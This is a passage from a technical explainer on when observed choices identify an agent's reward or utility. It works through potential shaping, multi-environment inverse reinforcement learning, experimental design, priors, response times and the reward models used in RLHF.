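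Under the true reward, an agent in B should stay there, for a total of 10. But the shaped reward is still 9 for each attempt to switch from A, so pushing at the locked door forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Leaving B is therefore worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71, while staying for one more step before leaving is worth 0.9 × 71 = 63.9. A planner that maximised the shaped reward would leave B at once and push at the door forever, so its total true reward would be 0.

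While the door opened, an agent had to incur the penalty of 10 for leaving B each time before it could collect the reward of 9 again. With the door locked, it incurs the penalty only once and then keeps collecting the 9 indefinitely.

A small enough error of the same kind would do no harm. If the observer's reward contained only a fraction t of this shaping, staying in B forever would be worth 10(1 − t) and leaving would be worth 71t, so a perfect maximiser would leave only if t were above about 0.12.

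The failure also depends on whether the reward of 9 is for trying to switch or for arriving in B. Cao and colleagues note that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment if the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A failed attempt would then earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the planner would stay in B. But as long as the door always opens, every attempt ends in an arrival, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which version is right.

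### Adding information across environments

If the same θ governs an agent's choices in several environments, the log-likelihoods of the separate records add up, and so do their Hessians. With n₁ trajectories from one environment and n₂ from another, the expected Hessian is

H = n₁H₁ + n₂H₂.

Neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so the curvature vᵀHv in a direction v is zero only if both of its terms are zero. A direction is therefore null for the combined record only if it is null in both environments.

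With the door open and one choice observed in each state, the Hessian for the rewards for switching from A, staying in B and switching from B had eigenvalues of 0.66, 0.17 and 0. Suppose the observer also sees one choice in A with the door locked. Both actions leave the agent in A, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward for trying to switch, and the feature difference is (1, 0, 0). At θ = 0 and β = 1, this choice adds ¼ to the first diagonal entry of the Hessian. The eigenvalues become 0.68, 0.34 and 0.054. None of them is zero, so the observer can recover all three rewards.

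An agent locked in A reveals nothing about B, and this record alone would determine only one number, but it is the number the first record could not determine. A softmax agent pushes at the locked door half the time under the true reward, but would push almost every time under the shaped reward.

Observing the agent in a second environment with the same null directions would not help identify its reward, just as observing the commuter for more days at the same toll did not help.

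The Hessian of a new environment can also be used to estimate the loss that an error in the recovered reward causes there. For a softmax agent and a small error u in the weights, the loss is about uᵀH_new u/(2β), where H_new is the Fisher information for one trajectory in the new environment. An error of any size causes no loss if it lies along a null direction of the new environment. Even with unlimited data from the old environment, the recovered reward can still be wrong along any null direction of that environment, so transfer is guaranteed to be exact only if all of those directions are also null in the new one.

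### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give the condition under which two environments determine the reward of a softmax agent up to a constant. Let ψ be a potential for the first environment and χ a potential for the second, which may have a different discount factor γ̃. The two environments are value-distinguishing if

γ E[ψ(s′) | s, a] − ψ(s) = γ̃ Ẽ[χ(s′) | s, a] − χ(s) for every s and a

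holds only when at least one of the potentials is constant. In other words, no reward change is potential shaping in both environments, apart from adding a constant.

The open and locked doors pass this test. Staying in A gives −0.1ψ(A) = −0.1χ(A), so χ(A) = ψ(A). Switching from A gives 0.9ψ(B) − ψ(A) = −0.1χ(A). Substituting χ(A) = ψ(A) gives ψ(B) = ψ(A), so ψ is constant.

Watching two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, even in the same environment. In the two-state example, an agent that ignored the future would switch from A half the time under the original reward and almost always under the shaped one. But different discount factors don't help with the person who works and rests on alternate days, because this person's actions don't affect what kind of day comes next.

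All this assumes that the agents have the same reward, which the data can sometimes contradict. In the two-state example, the two policies supply four numbers, while the reward has only three unknowns if the observer ignores the constant. If no reward fits all four numbers, the observer knows that some assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that with a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward fits, up to a constant.

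### Experiments on agents that never err

Two environments are rarely enough to recover the reward of a perfect maximiser. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an experimenter could learn about such an agent by choosing its environments. They assumed the reward depends only on the state.

Even with unlimited experiments, an experimenter cannot determine the level or scale of such an agent's reward, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and show that an experimenter who can place the agent in any environment can remove it with few experiments.

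The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. In each experiment, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices eliminate half of the remaining candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

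One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. With 100 states, it takes seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to estimate every other state's reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

Few real experimenters have such freedom. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, which happens to pass through square y. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from y. The experimenter can settle this by building a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, because an agent that then heads for y must value it.

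Their method picks the maze that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of rewards still consistent with the agent's observed behaviour. It needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy to achieve almost the same reduction. They simulated a 10 × 10 maze in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the agent was observed in only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and estimation rule.

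*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known reward specific to that task and a private reward that is the same in every task. The known reward fixes the scale of the private reward, which would otherwise be ambiguous. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the private reward of every state at once by varying the known rewards until the person switches actions.

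If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never recover the reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible and acts as if the θ at the centre were true. When its plan falls short by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates a better one. The demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller ellipsoid around what remains.

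Amin and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerance. For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer than a constant times d log(1/ε). The upper bound holds however the tasks are chosen, because although the learner gains no new information from a repeated task, it also has no new way to make a mistake.

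### How different the environments need to be

Two environments can satisfy the condition for recovery and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues warned that noise in the estimated policies could make the recovered reward unstable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) constructed an example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

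A softmax agent moves between a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. In one environment, its next state is bad with probability 3/4 whatever it does. In the other, its next state is bad with probability 1/4, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount δ. For any δ above zero, unlimited data from the two environments would determine the reward up to a constant.

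The opposite reward, which is −1 in the good state, also fits the first environment perfectly, because the agent's actions there make no difference. If δ is 0.01, β is 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent takes the special action 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and would take it 50.2 per cent under the opposite one. An observer would need about 49,000 choices in the bad state to separate these rates by two standard errors.

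Using the wrong reward in a new environment could substantially reduce the true reward an agent collects. Suppose the agent starts in the good state and can either stay there or leave for one step at a time. A perfect maximiser of the opposite reward would leave at every opportunity and collect a true total of 5.3, instead of the 10 it would collect by staying.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their spaces of null directions. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a null direction in every environment. The second smallest measures how close the environments come to sharing another null direction. It is about 32 degrees for the open and locked doors, but only about 0.4 degrees for the good and bad states with δ = 0.01.

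They prove that if a recovered reward explains the agent's behaviour in both environments to within ε̂, then the loss from using it in any other environment is at most

ε̂ / (c sin²(angle/2)),

where c depends on the problem. Dividing by sin²(angle/2) multiplies the error by about 13 for the two doors and by about 98,000 for the good and bad states.

The guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use. With rewards of up to 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, 1/c includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that their bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight. In their simulations, the angle was still a good guide to how well the recovered reward transferred. Two agents with the same reward crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward then worked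 better in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had changed places.

They also show that a reward learned in one environment works approximately in others that are similar enough, as measured by the largest principal angle. The sine of this angle is at most a constant times the change in the dynamics times γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. For a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, the guarantee therefore covers only small changes in the dynamics.

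### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations are often expensive, while changing the environment can be cheap. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues give a method for choosing which of a fixed list of environments to use next:

1. Collect demonstrations in each environment in turn. This warm-up makes the first estimate of θ reliable enough to guide later choices.
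2. Estimate θ from all the demonstrations so far.
3. At that estimate, compute the Hessian for each environment on the list, and add up the Hessians for the environments already used.
4. For each environment, compute its information gain. This is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions, of the information it would add to the information already collected.
5. Collect the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain, and return to step 2.

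Suppose the observer has 100 units of information about one combination of weights and one unit about another. An environment that adds five units about the first combination has a gain of 0.05, while one that adds half a unit about the second has a gain of 0.5. The method chooses the second environment, although it adds less information in total.

After the warm-up, the recovered reward's loss in an environment is at most that environment's gain times a bound on the squared error, measured in the Hessian norm. An environment with a small gain depends only on combinations of weights that the observer already knows well.

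Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the list of environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had proved a similar rate for the error in a single environment. After the warm-up, the rate depends on the number of identifiable dimensions but not on the length of the list. The guarantee for cycling through the environments in turn gets worse as the list grows, because that approach keeps returning to environments that can add little new information.

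For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, for directions that are null in every listed environment but matter in the new one. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, if every listed environment had an open door, no selection of them would provide the reward information a planner needs when the door is locked.

In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the benefit depended on the list of environments. If all the environments had the same null directions, the method's choice made no difference. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, for two kinds of list with ten environments each.

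| How the method chose environments | Loss × 100, evenly varied list | Loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Largest information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Largest information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Where the current estimate seemed likely to do worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one every time | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the improvement came from using more than one environment. Choosing the environments carefully mattered more on the uneven list, where some were nearly redundant.

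The largest saving came in a test with 100 mazes, where the version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The proof does not cover this version, and the one it does cover took about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

The method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. As with the locked door, the observer learned about the reward by watching what the agent did when it could not get what it wanted.

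These tests used small environments, linear rewards and a known β. Villin and colleagues show that the guarantees still hold when β is wrong, but with an extra error that does not shrink with more demonstrations.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Economists often have data from only one environment and want to predict the effect of a new policy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when this is possible without knowing the true utility function. A prediction is identified if it is the same under every utility function that fits the observed choices.

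Suppose an official fines the agent in the two-state example 0.5 each time it stays in B. The fine lowers the original and shaped rewards by the same amount, so they still differ by potential shaping and predict the same behaviour. Suppose the official instead halves the agent's reward for staying in B. The original reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.5, but the shaped reward remains 0. With β = 1, the original reward now predicts that the softmax agent will stay in B 69 per cent of the time, while the shaped reward still predicts 84 per cent.

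The general condition uses an anchor action J. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and let

M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

The observed policy determines the rewards for action a as M_a times the unknown rewards for J, plus a known amount. Suppose a policy change multiplies the rewards for each action a by a matrix D_a, adds known amounts and may alter the dynamics, which turns M_a into M̃_a. Then Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the new behaviour is identified exactly when

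D_a M_a = M̃_a D_J for every action a other than J.

If the policy change only adds known amounts to the rewards, every D_a is the identity matrix and the dynamics stay the same, so the condition always holds. It also holds if the change removes an action but doesn't change the states or the effects of the other actions. If only the dynamics change, the condition requires M̃_a = M_a, which is false for the locked door. The condition usually fails for a subsidy that cuts some costs by a percentage, because the size of the subsidy depends on those costs, whose level is unknown.

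Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied this to American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost to change the use of a field. An earlier model had set some of these switching costs to zero because the observed choices could not determine them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale price of land as evidence of its value to the owner, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The two models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and sometimes these were in opposite directions.

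Correct restrictions on the utility function can make more predictions possible. For example, if the effect of market conditions on profits has a known form, an economist can often predict how firms would respond to more volatile demand. Without that restriction, the prediction would usually fail the condition because more volatile demand changes the dynamics.

An economist may be able to predict behaviour under a policy without being able to measure the change in welfare. If a policy halved every reward in the two-state example, the original and shaped rewards would still predict the same behaviour as each other. But a perfect maximiser in B would lose 5 under the original reward, where staying there for ever was worth 10, and nothing under the shaped reward, where staying was worth 0. When a policy instead adds known amounts to the rewards, both the behaviour and the welfare change are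 identified.

If a prediction is not identified, it may still be possible to bound it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to compute such bounds and how mild assumptions can narrow them. Suppose the observer of the open door knew that every reward lay between −1 and 1. That would not determine the reward, but it would rule out any shaping large enough to make a perfect maximiser leave B when the door is locked, so every remaining reward would predict that the agent stays in B.

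## Better-chosen questions, priors and other kinds of data

An observer who has only watched the commuter at a £2 toll knows that 20 times the weight on time, minus twice the weight on money, equals 1. To settle on a single pair of weights, the observer could raise the toll and keep watching. They could also borrow a value from a study of other commuters. If weights on money in that study averaged 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, this commuter's weight on time would be about 0.1, give or take 0.005. Or they could set the weight on money to zero, which makes the weight on time 0.05.

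Only the higher toll yields new information about the commuter. The borrowed value is an assumption used in place of information, and setting the weight to zero is a convention that picks one utility function from a set of equivalent ones. The results can look alike because statistical software will print an estimate and a standard error in all these cases.

New choices add curvature to the Hessian from the commuter's behaviour, and a borrowed value adds curvature from the other study. A convention deletes a row and a column from the Hessian without adding curvature. The zero eigenvalue disappears because the parameters can no longer vary in the null direction.

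### When a convention is harmless

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use a convention that does no harm. Suppose an official decides whether to quarantine travellers who may be infected. A traveller is infected or not, and the official quarantines them or not, so the official's losses consist of four numbers. Adding the same amount to both losses for infected travellers changes no decision, because the official can't choose who is infected. The same is true for uninfected travellers, and multiplying all four losses by a positive number changes nothing either. Only one number is left:

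c = cost of a needless quarantine / (cost of a needless quarantine + cost of a missed infection),

where each cost is the extra loss compared with the right decision for that traveller. Laidlaw and Russell therefore set the loss from a right decision to zero, the loss from a needless quarantine to c and the loss from a missed infection to 1 − c. Anyone can use these numbers to predict the official's decisions. But the zeros don't mean that the official is indifferent to how many travellers are infected.

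The same equation can be a convention for one purpose and an assumption for another. An observer who sets the weight on money to zero correctly predicts that the commuter pays £2 to save 20 minutes on 73 per cent of days. But they also predict that the commuter pays £4 just as often, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

*Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* criticizes applications of prospect theory for often imposing restrictions with little or no justification, probably to keep the models tractable. For example, some researchers make loss aversion easier to estimate by assuming that gains and losses have the same curvature, although people whose two curvatures differ would make different choices.

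### Optimal design

Optimal design means choosing questions to maximise some measure of the Fisher information. One measure is the smallest eigenvalue, which sets the precision of the worst-determined combination of weights. Another is the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. The volume of the region of plausible weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. Changing the units of the features can change which design is best by the smallest eigenvalue, but not by the determinant, because it multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor.

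Suppose the observer adds one choice between two options with feature difference d. The determinant becomes

det(H + w d dᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + w dᵀH⁻¹d), where w = β²p(1 − p).

The term dᵀH⁻¹d is the variance of the observer's current estimate of the utility difference between the options. A good question is therefore one where the observer is very unsure of that difference but the agent is probably close to indifferent.

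After the nearly degenerate traveller has made 1,000 sets of choices, asking once more about an option that saves ten minutes and a pound would raise the determinant by 0.1 per cent. A choice between options that differ by one point of comfort would raise it by 10 per cent, and a choice between saving ten minutes and saving a pound would raise it by 76 per cent. One answer to that last question would cut the standard error in the worst-determined direction from 1.23 to 0.93.

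The best question depends on p, and so on the weights the observer is trying to find. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues therefore choose each question based on the previous answers. After every answer, their method finds the most probable parameters so far. For each candidate question, it then calculates the determinant that would follow from either answer and averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question with the highest average. To avoid keeping people waiting, Toubia and colleagues calculated every possible path through 16 questions in advance and stored the paths in a table of 65,535 rows.

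Toubia and colleagues tested their adaptive method online against a common alternative, in which people go down a list of paired gambles and mark the row where their preference switches. Both tasks took about three minutes. They estimated prospect theory parameters from people's answers and used them to predict what those people would pay for eight other gambles. The predictions were significantly more accurate for the 125 people who answered the adaptive questions than for the 128 who used the lists. The adaptive method also pooled information across people, so better questions may not explain the whole improvement. In a similar test of time preferences, they used the same pooled estimation for both groups. The predictions were then equally accurate, but the 20 adaptive questions took significantly less time than the 75 choices in the lists.

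### Pairs of gambles that change places

Most experimenters use a fixed list of questions. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) shows how much the list matters when a person gets utility x^ρ from x units of money and chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β. Suppose gamble A pays 41 with probability 63 per cent and 18 otherwise, and gamble B pays 56 with probability 98 per cent and 8 otherwise. A risk-averse person with ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with ρ = 1.2 and β = 0.0188 both choose B 74 per cent of the time.

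B is better for both of them, so choosing it reveals little about either. If someone chooses A, the observer can attribute that to noise. A pair of gambles is more useful if which one is better changes somewhere in the plausible range of ρ. The log-odds of a choice are β times the difference in expected utility, so where the two gambles are equally good, a small change in β doesn't affect the log-odds, and a choice between the gambles gives information only about ρ.

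Olschewski and colleagues compared three sets of 60 pairs of gambles. The first was random. The second, often used in earlier studies, left out pairs where one gamble is plainly better. In the third, the preferred gamble in every pair switched at some value of ρ between 0.2 and 2.8. They simulated each set 10,000 times for people with ρ = 0.8 and for people with ρ = 1.2, who chose the better gamble about 80 per cent of the time.

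| Set of gambles | Average error in ρ | Estimates of ρ wrong by more than 0.2 | Average error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 46% | 72% | 447% |
| No plainly better gamble | 21% | 42% | 168% |
| Order changes with ρ | 12% | 17% | 76% |

An error of more than 0.2 in ρ is enough to make a risk-averse person with ρ = 0.8 look risk-seeking. With 180 pairs that change order, the average error in ρ fell to about 5 per cent, which the other sets could not match with any realistic number of choices. Sixty different pairs gave estimates at least as good as 15 pairs shown four times each, even for β, which measures consistency.

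Even with the better questions, the correlation between the estimates of ρ and β was about −0.7 in every set. Olschewski and colleagues tried to remove it by standardising utility. In one version, they rescaled the expected utilities of all the gambles in the set to run from 0 to 1, whatever the value of ρ. With the pairs that change order, this weakened the correlation to about −0.07 and reduced the average error in β to less than 30 per cent, but the average error in ρ rose from 12 to 26 per cent.

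Rescaling alone can't explain that rise. Within one set of gambles, dividing every utility by a number that depends on ρ has the same effect as dividing β by that number. The two versions of the model can therefore produce the same choice probabilities, and the value of ρ that best fits a given record should be the same in both. Something else in the simulations must have differed, perhaps the amount of noise or the limits on the search for the best fit. Redefining β does lower the correlation, but it adds no information about ρ.

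Another version divides each difference in expected utility by a measure of how widely the two gambles' outcomes vary in utility. The divisor changes from pair to pair, so no single change in β can undo it, and using it is therefore an assumption about how people err. For simulated people who erred in that way, estimates of ρ were off by an average of 12 per cent and estimates of β by 24 per cent.

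### Stated probabilities and doubtful cases

In the earlier umbrella example, one person put the chance of rain at 20 per cent and would lose 10 units from a soaking, while another put it at 50 per cent and would lose 4, so they behaved the same way. Suppose each now chooses between losing 1 unit for certain and running a stated 20 per cent risk of a soaking. With β = 1, the first person takes the certain loss 73 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent.

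When probabilities are stated, a person's choices depend on their utilities but not on their own beliefs. *Adding Risky Choices* traces the idea to Anscombe and Aumann, who in 1963 combined bets on horses, whose chances are a matter of opinion, with lotteries whose odds everyone knows.

If β is known, the gambles add information about utilities, and having to estimate beliefs as well does not reduce the amount they add. The umbrella choices provide no separate information about how much the first person would mind a soaking, but 500 of the gambles would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.5. *Adding Risky Choices* reports that including such gambles in simulations improved the recovery of utilities, although the gain was very small in Helzner's simulations, described earlier.

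Laidlaw and Russell found that doubtful cases also reveal more about a decision-maker's preferences than clear ones when the decision-maker never errs. Suppose an official loses c by quarantining an uninfected traveller and 1 − c by releasing an infected one. If the traveller is infected with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from quarantine and q(1 − c) from release, so the official quarantines whenever q is at least c. If a perfect test has shown whether each traveller is infected, all officials make the same decisions whatever their c, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover it. When some cases are doubtful, c is the value of q at which the official switches from release to quarantine.

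To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

n = log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases with probabilities near c. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. If only a tenth of the cases are doubtful, it takes about 740. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many for a softmax agent, because this official applies the threshold without error.

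The result depends on Laidlaw and Russell's assumption that the observer and the official both know the true probabilities. Without it, the observer cannot tell whether an official who quarantines people at a 10 per cent risk thinks quarantine does little harm or overestimates the risk.

The analysis does allow for decision-makers who ignore some of the evidence, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a heart attack. If the observer knows what the doctor looks at, a formula of the same form applies. If not, recovery requires further conditions, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

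### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the time they take can show how strong a preference is even when they always choose the same option. A common model assumes that evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the difference in utility, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of the options.

Suppose the threshold is set so that choices follow a softmax rule with β = 1. The Fisher information about a utility difference u is then p(1 − p) from the choice alone, and tanh(u/2)/(2u), the average decision time, from the choice and the time together. The two are equal when u is 0, so the time adds nothing when the person is indifferent. Recording the time multiplies the information by about 15 when u is 5, and by about 1,100 when u is 10. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the threshold and can subtract the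 time spent reading the question and pressing a button.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also reports that response times helped most on questions where people had strong preferences. Using them sped up learning in simulations based on three real datasets. *Preference Learning with Response Time* proves that a method using estimated response times can learn a reward as fast as it would if the average time for each question were known in advance.

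Response times can also replace an assumption about the form of the noise in choices. Fehr and co-authors give a condition on the distribution of response times under which choices reveal preferences whatever form the noise takes. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024) applied a method of this kind to two sets of choices between gambles, and the method predicted new choices better than standard utility models did.

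The largest check on real choices is less encouraging. Hellmann and Pachur fitted a model that combined evidence accumulation with prospect theory to 199,157 choices by 1,388 people in 14 datasets. The datasets varied considerably in whether people decided faster when their preferences were stronger, and the model fitted some datasets much better than others. Its estimates agreed closely with those from a model that ignored response times, with concordance correlations between 0.73 and 0.87. The true parameters are unknown, so the comparison can't show which estimates were better.

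### How a prior adds curvature

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the observer believes about θ before seeing the choices. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior, the distribution after seeing them, is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant. If the prior is normal with covariance matrix D, the Hessian of the negative log-posterior is

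H + D⁻¹.

The Hessian for the traveller whose choices determined only the sum of the weights on time and money had eigenvalues of 2.5, 0 and 0. An independent prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each weight raises them to 3.5, 1 and 1. Recording each choice a hundred times changes them to 251, 1 and 1. The observer then learns a great deal about the sum but nothing about the other two directions, where all the curvature still comes from the prior.

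If the prior's standard deviation were 0.1 instead, the eigenvalues for the original record would be 102.5, 100 and 100, and the 95 per cent interval for the weight on comfort would extend only 0.2 either side of its centre. The traveller has never chosen between options that differ in comfort, so this narrow interval comes entirely from the prior and is not a precise measurement.

A prior can make the data seem informative about a null direction. Suppose the observer's prior centres the weights on time and money at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the observer then learns from the choices that the weights add up to 2. The posterior means are 0.4 for time and 1.6 for money, because the prior allows the weight on money to vary more. The expected difference (time minus money) has moved from 0 to −1.2, and its standard deviation has fallen from 2.2 to 1.8, although none of the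 choices traded time against money. For any given value of the sum, the distribution of the difference is still the same as in the prior.

A simple check is to double the width of the prior and fit the model again. Intervals determined mainly by the observed behaviour will hardly change, while those determined by the prior will roughly double in width.

### Borrowing from other people

A hierarchical model estimates the distribution of parameters across a group and uses it as a prior for each member. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) applied this approach in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*. When several sets of parameters fit a person's choices almost equally well, their method favours the set more typical of the population. They report that the resulting individual estimates were significantly more reliable than those from other common methods.

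Suppose a traveller's choices give a weight on time of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.85, and weights in the population average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 1.4 with a standard error of 0.43. If the population distribution is right, combined estimates are closer to the truth on average than estimates from choices alone. But if this traveller really has a weight of 2.5, the combined estimate makes them look more typical than they are. Pulling every estimate towards the same average can also make repeated estimates agree better without making each one more accurate.

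Pooling can't supply information that is missing from everyone's choices. If every traveller faced the same uninformative menus, the pooled data would not determine how the difference between the two weights is distributed either. If travellers faced different trade-offs, the pooled data could reveal the average weight on each feature, provided that the people who faced one kind of trade-off were similar to those who faced another.

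An empirical prior comes from an earlier dataset instead of the group being studied. Spektor and Kellen tested Gershman's proposal to use such priors in models of learning from rewards. They simulated people whose parameters came from the prior itself, the most favourable case, and measured recovery by r², the squared correlation between true and estimated values. The prior raised r² by 0.1 for both parameters in the simplest model, but in a model with four parameters it lowered r² from 0.44 to 0.22 for the tendency to repeat choices.

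Spektor and Kellen then examined prospect theory, using two experiments in which people accepted or rejected 64 bets with an even chance of winning or losing. In the first, gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, and most people seemed loss averse. In the second, gains went up to $20 and losses up to $40, and people tended to seem slightly less sensitive to losses than to gains. The table shows how well loss aversion was recovered for simulated people who resembled those in the first experiment and faced the same bets.

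| Prior | Width of the 95% interval, as a share of the permitted range | Intervals containing the true value | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same experiment | 16% | 66% | 0.74 |
| From the other experiment | 10% | 31% | 0.72 |
| Uniform | 36% | 78% | 0.52 |

The prior from the wrong experiment gave the narrowest intervals, but more than two thirds of them did not contain the true value. The r² barely fell, because a correlation doesn't measure bias.

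The 66 per cent is suspicious because, when the true parameters are drawn from the prior and the model is correct, 95 per cent intervals contain the truth 95 per cent of the time, however uninformative the data are. Spektor and Kellen attribute the shortfall to sloppiness, but sloppiness should only make the intervals wider. Part of the shortfall must come from how they computed or approximated the posterior, and the same problem may have lowered the 31 per cent figure.

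Changing the experiment worked more consistently. In the simplest learning model, doubling the number of trials raised r² for β from 0.52 to 0.62. Offering four options instead of two raised it to 0.61 with no extra trials, and a design that also showed people the payoffs of the options they didn't choose raised it to 0.64.

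## What this means for learning human values from choices

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want, instead of having someone write it down. Chatbot developers do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

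### Reward models trained on comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the softmax rule for two options. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β is 1, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward doesn't change the difference in reward between two answers to that prompt, so every choice probability stays the same. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves this for rankings of several answers, where a factor of exp(f(x)) cancels from every term.

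The trained language model doesn't depend on f(x) either. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original policy, π₀. If the weight on this penalty is 1/β, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. (This β belongs to the language model in training, not to the person comparing answers.)

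If the reward is θ·φ(x, y), the Hessian is the one given earlier for choices between two options, where d is now the difference between the two answers' features:

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

When the two answers appear in random order, the differences average to zero, so H is their weighted covariance matrix multiplied by the total weight. If the compared answers never differ on a feature, that feature's row and column in H are all zeros.

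Suppose an assistant could search a user's old emails for relevant facts, but people had only compared answers written without such a search. Those comparisons don't show whether people would find the search helpful or intrusive. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that utilities are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

The reward model will still score an answer that uses the emails, and the score will depend partly on how the model started out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models. Early in training, the Llama models favoured words about agency, while the Gemma models favoured words about communion, or closeness to others. More preference data narrowed the gap, so at least part of it lay in weakly determined directions rather than null ones. But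 the original language model could still have a substantial effect after very large amounts of data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they were built on.

Unreliable raters add another ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies raters whose reliability is unknown and who may systematically pick the worse answer. Their comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant and a multiplier, which can be negative. If two raters always disagree with a third, either the third or the other two may be picking the worse answers. This is the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Developers can solve it only by assuming something about the raters, such as that most are honest.

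### Disagreement and anchor ratings

People often disagree about which answer is better, and the Bradley–Terry formula can represent that disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards. An even split gives both answers the same reward, whether all the raters are indifferent or half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

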